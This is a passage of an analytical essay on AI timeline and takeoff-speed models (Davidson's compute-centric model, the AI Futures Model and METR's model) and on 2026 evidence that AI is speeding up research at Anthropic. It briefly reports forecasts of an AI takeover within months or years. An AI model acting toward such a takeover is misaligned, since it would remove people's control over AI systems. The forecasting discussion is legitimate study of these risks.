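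Most forecasters are unsure about several of these numbers. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 1 or 4 OOMs, and the base speed is equally likely to be 1 or 2 OOMs a year. Across the four possible combinations, the correlation between arrival date and takeoff length is 0.02, because the two effects almost cancel. If the base speed is instead equally likely to be 1 or 4 OOMs a year, later arrivals go with longer takeoffs.

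The effect of the gap also depends on which end of it is held fixed. The table keeps AGI 6 OOMs away, so narrowing the gap moves the 20% mark closer to AGI. If the 20% mark is instead kept 2 OOMs away, a 4-OOM gap still puts AGI in year 4, but a 1-OOM gap puts it in year 2.5. A narrower gap then makes AGI arrive earlier and takeoff faster. This second version becomes more useful as AI approaches the 20% mark, because people can then estimate the start of takeoff better than its end.

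### The parts of Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model follows the same logic but lets the speed of progress change from year to year. Its estimate of the compute AGI needs comes mostly from an earlier report by Cotra, which drew on comparisons with biological brains and on trends in machine learning. Davidson's median was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while the largest training run in 2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

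Davidson's best guess for the gap was 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about 5 OOMs. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest only 1 or 2 OOMs. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of the report's reviewers objected that much of this evidence doesn't measure the right thing, because some jobs are far harder for AI than others, relative to how hard people find them. A gap measured within one kind of task can therefore be much too small. The reviewer thought that several of the estimates were lower bounds and that Davidson should rely on the largest of them instead of averaging.

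Davidson assumed that investors and governments would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run would then roughly triple each year until it reached a limit. In his model, AI also takes over a growing share of research on software and chips, so progress accelerates during takeoff.

Davidson's rough calculation, which left out any help from AI, gave a takeoff of 8 years. The additional bottlenecks in the full model raised this to 12 years, and including AI's help cut it to 5. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff was about 3 years, partly because some of the wider gaps were incompatible with AGI being easy to build.

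The toy model's doubling of speed at the 20% mark is a little higher than Davidson's estimates. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter companion piece, Davidson guesses that AI would by then make AI research 1.3 times as fast under conservative assumptions and 1.8 times as fast under somewhat aggressive ones. The higher figure assumes that AI can do 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research by the time it can do 20% of those in the whole economy.

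### Which way each part moves arrival and takeoff

According to Davidson, takeoff speed depends most on how much compute AGI needs and second most on the size of the gap. Making AGI harder to build only delays its arrival in the toy model, but in Davidson's model it also lengthens takeoff. One reason is that the gap can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI, so if AGI is close, the gap must be small. Another is that if AGI is easy to build, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, so developers can cross much of the gap by using more of the chips that already exist.

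To test the strength of this effect, Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to late 2033, and the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. Davidson's personal odds of a takeoff shorter than a year rose from about 25% to 40% with the lower requirement, according to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

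The same piece gives reasons why a late takeoff could be slow. By then the largest training run might already use as many of the world's chips as it can, and chip designers might be close to the physical limits of current technology. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without assuming AGI needs at least 10^38 FLOP, so in this model a takeoff that long almost guarantees that AGI arrives late.

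An easy AGI might have the opposite effect on the stage after AGI. If AGI takes 10^36 FLOP to train, Davidson estimates that there will be enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies when it arrives. If it takes less than 10^28, there may be too few copies to speed up research much, although Davidson still expects superintelligence within a year of AGI. Altman similarly argues that an early AGI would have fewer spare chips to use.

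If the requirement for AGI is held fixed, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but brings AGI forward, as in the first version of the toy model. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* asks Davidson to point this out wherever it comes up, because the reviewer found it so counterintuitive. It is especially easy to miss because Davidson calls a narrow gap "aggressive", meaning it makes takeoff faster, even though it delays AGI. Davidson concluded that AGI would probably come after 2060 only if it needed a great deal of compute and the gap was also narrow, because with a wide gap weaker AI would help to build AGI sooner.

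For most of the other main inputs, a change that makes AGI arrive earlier also makes takeoff faster. Higher returns to software research and faster growth in spending both have this effect. Anything that limits the benefit of extra researchers delays AGI and slows takeoff. Davidson ranks this limit third in importance for takeoff speed. If doubling the number of researchers barely raised the rate of progress, millions of AI researchers would achieve little more than the people they replaced.

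The forecast also depends on how much AI can gain by thinking for longer. Davidson estimated that extra thinking time could reduce the training needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and that including this would bring AGI forward by about five years. The version of the model that the reviewer examined left it out by default, which the reviewer considered a serious omission because developers would almost certainly use the option. The reasoning models that labs have released since 2024 do use extra thinking time.

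The reviewer also doubted that better software simply multiplies compute. In one comparison, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew with compute. If that trend continued from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, a fixed multiplier would underestimate the gain by a factor of about 150. AGI would then arrive earlier than Davidson's model implies. Takeoff would probably be faster too, as long as training runs kept growing during it.

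### Correlations entered by hand

Some of the correlation in Davidson's simulations comes from how he chose the inputs. Simulations with a high requirement for AGI tended to have a wider gap, because an AGI that needs some kind of training that takes a great deal of compute is more likely to come long after AI that can do 20% of tasks. Simulations with a low requirement tended to have faster growth in spending, because it is easier to multiply a small budget than a large one. Each of these choices makes an early AGI more likely to have a fast takeoff. Davidson thinks the correlations between inputs are probably too strong.

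Davidson also discarded and redrew any combination of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This reduced the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. It is a reasonable way to use what people knew about AI at the time, but it removes the cases in which AGI is close and the gap is wide, where an early AGI would follow a long takeoff.

To rank the inputs by importance, Davidson changed one at a time and kept the others fixed. This shows what each input does in the model, but someone who sees AGI arrive early learns about all the inputs at once. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* therefore also asks for the correlation of each input with arrival and takeoff across all the simulations. An input with little direct effect on takeoff could still predict takeoff well because it tends to go with a narrow gap.

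### Newer inputs for the same model

With Davidson's original best guesses, the interactive version of the model put full automation in about 2040. That estimate is now outdated because AI has advanced much faster than the inputs implied. In early 2025, someone updated the model using Epoch AI data showing that the effective compute of leading models was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original inputs. This change alone moved full automation to late 2034.

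The update also assumed that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's best guess for the distance from 1% to 100% automation is 6 orders of magnitude, so this assumption lowered the requirement for AGI from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32. Together, the two changes moved full automation to late 2028. Averaging over a range of scenarios, including some in which progress slows, gave 2030. The AI Futures Project likewise finds that updated inputs give a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

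Takeoff from 20% to full automation also shortened, from about 4 years to 2 or 3. The next stage, from AGI to superintelligence, took another year or two. The update mainly raised the speed of progress and lowered the requirement for AGI, so the toy model would predict both earlier arrival and faster takeoff.

The update also works forward to AGI from what AI could already do in 2024, so a wider gap now delays AGI instead of bringing it forward. Its cautious scenario has a gap of 8 OOMs between 1% and full automation, and AGI arrives around 2035. Its most aggressive scenario has a gap of 4.5 OOMs, and AGI arrives in 2026, though other inputs also differ between the two.

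### Three stages in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model from December 2025 first estimates when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder. The forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon and guess how long a horizon AI needs to count as an Automated Coder. Lifland's estimate is about 130 years, far longer than any task in METR's tests. Together, the extrapolation and the guess give the effective compute needed for the milestone. The model then simulates how soon a lab will have that much, as its compute grows and AI does more of the coding.

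The next stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI writes all the code by then, so progress depends on its research taste, meaning how well it chooses experiments and learns from them. The forecasters assume that the best researchers get about 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, which helps a lab find software improvements that raise effective compute further.

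In the last stage, AI has replaced the human researchers and goes on to superintelligence. The forecasters ask whether better taste alone could keep progress accelerating, with no extra compute and no further gains in coding. The doubling ratio b is then:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Here β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and m is how many times AI's research taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. The formula for b is the same as before, with m/β as the returns to research. With median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Takeoff can still be fairly quick, because compute keeps growing and better coding also helps. In 38% of simulations, however, b is below 1, and better taste is enough to make progress accelerate.

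### Evidence for a link in the AI Futures Model

The forecasters compared these simulations with their earlier model for *AI 2027*, in which b was about 0.7. In the new model, b is below that value in 17% of all simulations and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. A superhuman coder is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. It is roughly equivalent to giving a lab 30 copies of its best coder for every coder it employs, with each copy working 30 times as fast.

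These figures imply that simulations with a b below 0.7 were about 2.6 times as likely as the others to reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The correlation is substantial, but early arrival is far from a guarantee of a very fast takeoff, since 65% of the 2027 simulations had a b of 0.7 or more.

One of the two causes the forecasters give for the link between arrival dates and takeoff speed is that some inputs, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find, determine how much automation speeds up research both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. This is a numerical version of the common-cause argument.

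The other cause is that the forecasters set up the simulations so that when AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste tends to improve quickly too. This assumption is plausible, since both kinds of progress could depend on how well AI learns from a given amount of training. But coding is much easier to check than research judgement, so AI could improve quickly at one and slowly at the other. The 35% figure reflects both causes, so it doesn't measure how strong the correlation would be without this assumption.

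A later start also makes takeoff longer in this model. A reader noticed that changing how fast the time horizon grows, which should matter mainly before the Automated Coder, lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than 4. One of the model's developers then delayed the Automated Coder until about the beginning of 2040 in two ways, and takeoff lasted about four years and two months each time. The developer explained this mainly by the slower growth of a lab's compute by then, though the shape of the automation curve may also contribute.

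This is a direct effect of the date on takeoff, and it would exist even if the forecasters knew exactly how hard it is to improve AI. They assume that growth in compute will slow as chip factories, investors and power supplies reach their limits. Kokotajlo's doubt about the model suggests the opposite effect, because it concerns how many chips will have accumulated by a later date rather than how fast the supply is growing.

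The forecasters' new model predicts a later arrival and a slower takeoff than their previous one, largely for different reasons. With typical inputs, it predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than before. About two of those years come from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before then. Takeoff is slower mostly because the forecasters now expect AI's research taste to improve more slowly.

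Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjust the model's results by judgement. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. But Lifland also raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of that milestone from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo also adjusted towards a later arrival and a faster takeoff. These changes shift the whole forecast, so they don't contradict the correlation between simulations, but they are large compared with many of the effects that the model calculates.

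### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR built one with 8, partly to see whether the conclusions would survive. METR's model describes software progress with one equation:

Rate of software progress = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, C is the lab's compute, and S is the efficiency of its software. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labor and compute help, and β is again how quickly ideas get harder to find. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so if AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people.

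The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. The model also leaves out research taste as a separate skill. It therefore covers only the time until AI can do nearly all AI research, not the takeoff that follows. Kwa notes that takeoff could be faster than the model suggests if superhuman taste made research far more efficient. Even without superhuman taste, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations.

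The model can still help link arrival dates to takeoff speed, because two inputs affect its arrival date far more than the others. One is β, which delays 99% automation when it is high and would also slow a later takeoff. The other is how quickly more effective compute turns into more automation. METR assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. From the middle of that range, reaching 99% takes about 3 more OOMs of effective compute at the fastest rate of automation Kwa considers, and about 9 at the slowest.

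This second input is much like Davidson's gap. Davidson found that a wide gap brings AGI forward, but when forecasters fix the starting point from evidence of what AI can do now, as this model does, a wider gap makes AGI later. A wider gap would also mean a longer takeoff on Davidson's definition, which starts at 20% automation.

Kwa found that, barring a stall or a deliberate slowdown in progress, 99% automation would arrive after 2036 only if automation were very slow and β were high. This result depends less on any single assumption than the AI Futures Model's forecasts do. According to METR, one assumption in that model about how the time horizon grows can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

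The simpler model also gives a reason to doubt that early automation must lead to a fast takeoff. In simulations that reach 99% automation around 2030, the number of human and AI researchers grows much faster than compute, so each researcher has far less compute than today, while in simulations that reach it around 2035, each has about as much as now. If research depends heavily on large experiments, an early takeoff would therefore start with a worse shortage of compute. This shortage has only a modest effect on the results because Kwa's equation lets labor replace compute fairly easily.

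### Shared parameters and what the forecasters assume

The table shows the effect of raising each input while the others stay the same. "Arrival" means AGI in Davidson's model, the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Model and 99% automation in METR's. METR's model has no separate takeoff stage, so the takeoff column comes from the other models, and from the toy model for the gap measured from today's AI.

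| If this is higher | Arrival | Takeoff | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective compute needed for the milestone | Later | Longer | Davidson, AI Futures |
| Gap, with the requirement for AGI fixed | Earlier | Longer | Davidson |
| Gap, measured from today's AI | Later | Longer | 2025 update, METR |
| Growth in compute and research staff | Earlier | Shorter | All three |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find | Later | Longer | All three |
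| Losses from having many researchers work at once | Later | Longer | All three |
| Bottlenecks from tasks AI can't do | Later | Longer | All three |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Little direct effect | Shorter | AI Futures |

Only one row links an early arrival to a longer takeoff, and that link assumes the requirement for AGI is held fixed. But counting rows is a poor way to estimate the strength of the overall correlation, which depends on how uncertain each input is and which inputs tend to go together. The forecasters chose much of this by judgement.

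The models also assume that ability rises continuously with effective compute. Davidson's model assumes that AGI will come from improving and enlarging the kinds of AI that existed in 2020, without a new approach, so it can't be used to test the argument that AGI might arrive late because of a missing idea and then take off suddenly. Davidson put the chance of a large jump in ability around human level at about 6%. After running the simulations, Davidson added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for such jumps.

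The models also don't explain why people invest in AI. In Davidson's model, spending rises on a set schedule after the "wake-up", and Kwa specifies in advance how compute and staff will grow. None of the forecasters' standard simulations include a government or lab that deliberately slows down, so the correlations aren't estimates of what a delay would do.

Nobody has been able to check the main feedback loop against history either. Kwa would like to run METR's model on data from before 2026, but AI did so little AI research before 2025 that there is little to compare it with. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected that for at least the next year, disagreements about how to model takeoff would matter more than new evidence about the inputs.

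## What progress up to December 2026 says about the link

By late 2026, AI was doing enough AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for METR to try to measure how much it speeds up progress. People building forecasting models had previously had to assume a value for this speedup. The result changed many forecasters' minds about when AGI will arrive. Whether they also changed their minds about takeoff speed shows how closely they think the two are linked.

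### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

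The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

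Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the same pace as before. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its successes. *METR Time Horizons* (early 2026) found that time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year,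 up from about 3-fold before 2024, and expected growth to slow again once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. If so, a change in how labs spend their compute could have temporarily sped up progress without any feedback from AI. But much of that faster growth happened during METR's baseline period, so this change probably can't explain all of a further doubling.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very unsure how to read it.

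Anthropic's estimates were fairly close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company credited AI with a large speedup, but one below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR read had a central estimate just under 2, though Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

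### Code, labor and overall progress

Several much larger numbers were already circulating. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount was flat until 2025, when it began to rise as Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

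Code is also only part of research. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, and all of them imply that AI has more than doubled researchers' effective output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

Asking researchers is easier but less reliable. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

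A claim of "4x productivity" can also mean different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes it to mean that AI helps as much as if every employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and when thinking. Its author thought a gain that large was very unlikely, but would have moved to much shorter timelines if they had learned it was real.

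In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's result to estimate the gain in labor it requires. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. If better software used to provide half of the growth in effective compute, and labs add training compute at the same rate as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total rate. If software used to provide two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because other causes may explain part of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for the software speedup.

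Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, speeding up software progress by a factor of 2 to 3 through labor alone takes 4 to 9 times as much labor (the square of the speedup). Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labor has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now helps Anthropic's researchers as much as making them ten times as fast at everything would.

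In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI's part of the overall speedup is 1.7-fold. That is close to the 1.72 obtained by adding 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to the starting value of 1.

| What increased at Anthropic | By how much | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8-fold | Company records |
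| Researchers' speed | About 12-fold | Informal reports by staff |
| Researchers' speed | About 10-fold, very uncertain | Cotra's calculation |
| Pace of overall progress | 1.9-fold | METR's benchmark estimate |
| Pace of overall progress, counting only AI's help | 1.7-fold | AI Futures Project |

Cotra's figure agrees with the staff reports but is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning that even eightfold overstates the gain. AI may have improved a great deal between the spring and October, or labor may matter more than experiments, in which case a smaller gain would be enough to account for her figure.

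For a given speedup in research, a larger gain in researchers' productivity is a sign of stronger bottlenecks, and therefore of a more gradual takeoff. Suppose software research is now going 2.5 times as fast. If this took ten times as much labor, a further hundredfold increase in labor would speed research up by only another factor of about six. If it took four times as much, the same increase would speed research up by another factor of about 21. This calculation assumes that labor keeps helping in the same way, and it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

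### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts

If early arrival and fast takeoff share a cause, someone who learns more about that cause should revise their forecasts of both. The AI Futures Project has published enough forecasts for readers to check whether its members do this.

| Forecast | Arrival | Takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | Slower |
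| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | Almost unchanged |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Somewhat slower |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Probably faster |

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the time between the two milestones barely changed. The revision rested mostly on evidence about coding. METR's time horizons were doubling faster than the forecasters had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. Such evidence is a reason to expect the Automated Coder sooner, but it gives little information about how quickly AI will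 improve afterwards.

In August the forecasters changed their model to include the time a lab needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. This made their predicted takeoff somewhat slower, while their predicted arrival dates moved slightly earlier for other reasons.

The November evidence was about AI's effect on the pace of research, which influences both timelines and takeoff speed. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's assessment, all the forecasters thought this AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

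The update focuses on arrival dates, but these probabilities also limit how long takeoff can be. Top-Expert-Dominating AI can do everything a Superhuman AI Researcher can, so it can't arrive first. If the forecasters give it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, they must think a Superhuman AI Researcher that appears in 2027 has at least a 35% chance of leading to it by the end of that year. A forecaster who gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance of arriving by then sees even odds that all the remaining steps will take less than 14 months in total. At the start of 2026, Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI were about three years apart.

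In November the forecasters revised their timelines and takeoff forecasts together. They kept only those of their existing simulations in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth. This method made a joint revision likely, because selecting simulations with rapid acceleration also selects the inputs that cause it, and some of those inputs shorten takeoff too.

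But even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. A model that gave the present situation such a low probability may be wrong in a way that the selection doesn't fix, and the forecasters have not worked out what went wrong. Simpler extrapolations give later dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher, mostly between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of them extends the speedups that staff report, and those reported speedups may be too high.

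The group's grading of *AI 2027* links timelines and takeoff speed in another way. In that scenario, takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence happens during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted, and later raised this to 75%. At 65%, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Scaling the speed of the whole scenario by one number automatically makes arrival later and takeoff longer, regardless of the evidence for either change.

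### Patel, Christiano and the wider surveys

Patel changed his forecast in the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. He also expects AI to fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, so he is forecasting both an early arrival and a fast takeoff. He hasn't said how long he used to expect takeoff to last.

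Christiano's change is more striking because he was the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. In November, he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. In a podcast with Patel, he said a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

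These are forecasts of takeover, which need not coincide with superintelligence. They are still hard to reconcile with the "slow" takeoff of Christiano's 2018 essay, because a takeover within three years would almost certainly come before world output had doubled over any four-year period. Kokotajlo described this situation, in which the point of no return comes before the growth, when he objected to economic yardsticks. Such a takeover wouldn't contradict the essay's other claim, that weaker AI would matter a great deal before AGI, and AI's help with research supports that claim.

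People who revise their views after reading the same report do not provide separate evidence. Not everyone changed their views as much, either. Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks they should have updated months earlier, since the labs had been describing this acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so METR's figure surprised him. A year earlier, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had concluded that fully automating AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that departed from existing trends.

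A larger panel gave very different dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens in the 21st century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

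The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, and a few occupations that are hard to automate could delay a milestone that requires all of them. But differences in definition explain only part of the gap. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to match the best experts at virtually all cognitive work, which is in most respects harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The two groups disagree by about twenty years on similar milestones. The panel's dates alone don't show whether it expects a long wait for AI that can automate research, or early automation of research followed by a very gradual takeoff.

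Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013 asked the same people about both timelines and takeoff speed. Respondents from the AGI conference gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of AI that matches humans in most professions, while the most cited AI researchers gave 2050. The conference group also gave higher chances of superintelligence within two years and within 30 years of that AI. The group with shorter timelines therefore expected faster takeoff, but this compares the medians of two groups, so it doesn't show that the individuals with the earliest dates expected the fastest takeoffs. The survey also predates language models.

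### Which views fit the record

The AI Futures Project defines takeoff as starting with the Automated Coder. Anthropic describes engineers who direct and review Claude's code, so the company had not yet reached that point in mid-2026. Almost everything METR measured therefore happened before takeoff by this definition. Davidson defines takeoff as starting when AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, so by his definition it may already have begun.

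If a software explosion is coming, AI should speed up research noticeably before it can do all of it. This has now happened at one company, apparently without faster growth in compute. It is the best evidence so far that early arrival and fast takeoff go together, since a strong feedback loop of AI improving its own software would produce both.

However, a lab's research pace could double without a feedback loop that keeps strengthening. If an AI did half of the lab's research work almost instantly, the pace would double. If the AI then learned to do no more of the work, the pace would stay at that level, no matter how early the doubling happened. Even after full automation, the returns to research could be too low to sustain acceleration.

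Progress so far gives less support to Altman's 2023 argument from scarce chips. Chips may become the main constraint, but research has so far accelerated without any extra growth in training compute. The other part of the case for gradual takeoff has more support, since weaker AI came first and its effect on research has grown over at least a year, but people who expect a fast takeoff from continuous progress also predicted this.

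The record mainly suggests that AI research is easier to speed up than it seemed to those who think difficulty makes AGI late and takeoff gradual. As recently as September, Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate is evidence against at least the simplest version of that position, but METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. Tests of research taste suggest that judgement about what to research might improve much more slowly. If it does, the benchmark score could keep accelerating while full automation is still some way off.

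The argument that a late arrival would lead to a sudden takeoff remains untested, because it is about worlds in which present methods stall. METR's findings make those worlds less likely but don't show what takeoff would be like in them. Byrnes expected language models to remain tools comparable to search engines, which is hard to reconcile with a 1.7-fold speedup of a leading lab. His main prediction, that language models will never reach superintelligence, could still be right.

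### Measurements that would separate them

The most useful measurement is how long each doubling of research speed takes. Suppose progress reached twice its old pace in October 2026 and reaches four times the old pace in October 2027, 12 months later. If it reaches eight times the old pace by June 2028, after another 8 months, the doubling ratio is about 0.7 and the loop is getting stronger. If that takes until April 2029, or 18 months, the ratio is 1.5 and the loop is weakening. The two cases can't be told apart until late 2027. The AI Futures Project's figure rose rapidly, from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, but two points aren't enough to tell whether the rise is speeding up.

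A lab would also have to report what went into each doubling. If it achieved the second by buying far more chips, or by moving chips from customers to research, the ratio would be weak evidence about software progress. The lab would need to measure researchers' productivity at the same time, because the clearest sign of a compute bottleneck is a pace of progress that rises only slightly after a huge increase in AI labor. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

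Evaluators could repeat the estimate on work that is hard to score, such as choosing research projects whose value becomes clear only months later. If this work accelerates as much as easily scored tasks, that would be strong evidence against the idea that judgement will hold AI back. Early coding automation could lead to a takeoff of several years if only the easily scored tasks accelerate.

Revenue is easier to observe, but its growth is easy to misread. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing steadily at 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic at about 10-fold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate rises even if neither company's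 does.

If progress on language models slowed sharply while AI companies kept earning enough to buy more chips every year, a late arrival and the hardware overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described would both become more likely. If investment in chips fell as well, AI could still arrive late, but much less hardware would be available when a new idea came.

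## Whether delaying advanced AI makes the takeoff faster

A deliberate delay doesn't make AGI any harder to build, so we can't use the correlations in forecasting models to predict how it would affect takeoff speed. The effect depends on which parts of AI development the delay stops. Opponents of a pause often warn that chips would accumulate during it, and Altman gave the same concern as one of his reasons for thinking an early AGI would be safer.

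### When takeoff starts at a fixed level

Suppose takeoff starts once effective compute has grown by 3 OOMs, and hardware and software each add 0.5 OOM a year. Takeoff then starts in year 3, when each has contributed 1.5 OOMs.

If governments stop software research for the first two years, hardware alone adds 1 OOM in that time. The other 2 OOMs take two more years, so takeoff starts in year 4. By then hardware has contributed 2 OOMs, so labs start takeoff with about three times as much hardware as they would have without the pause. Software has contributed only 1 OOM, so AI can still find gains that people would otherwise have found before takeoff.

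| Two-year pause in | Takeoff starts | Hardware growth by then | Software growth by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Year 3 | 32-fold | 32-fold |
| Software | Year 4 | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| Hardware | Year 4 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Both | Year 5 | 32-fold | 32-fold |

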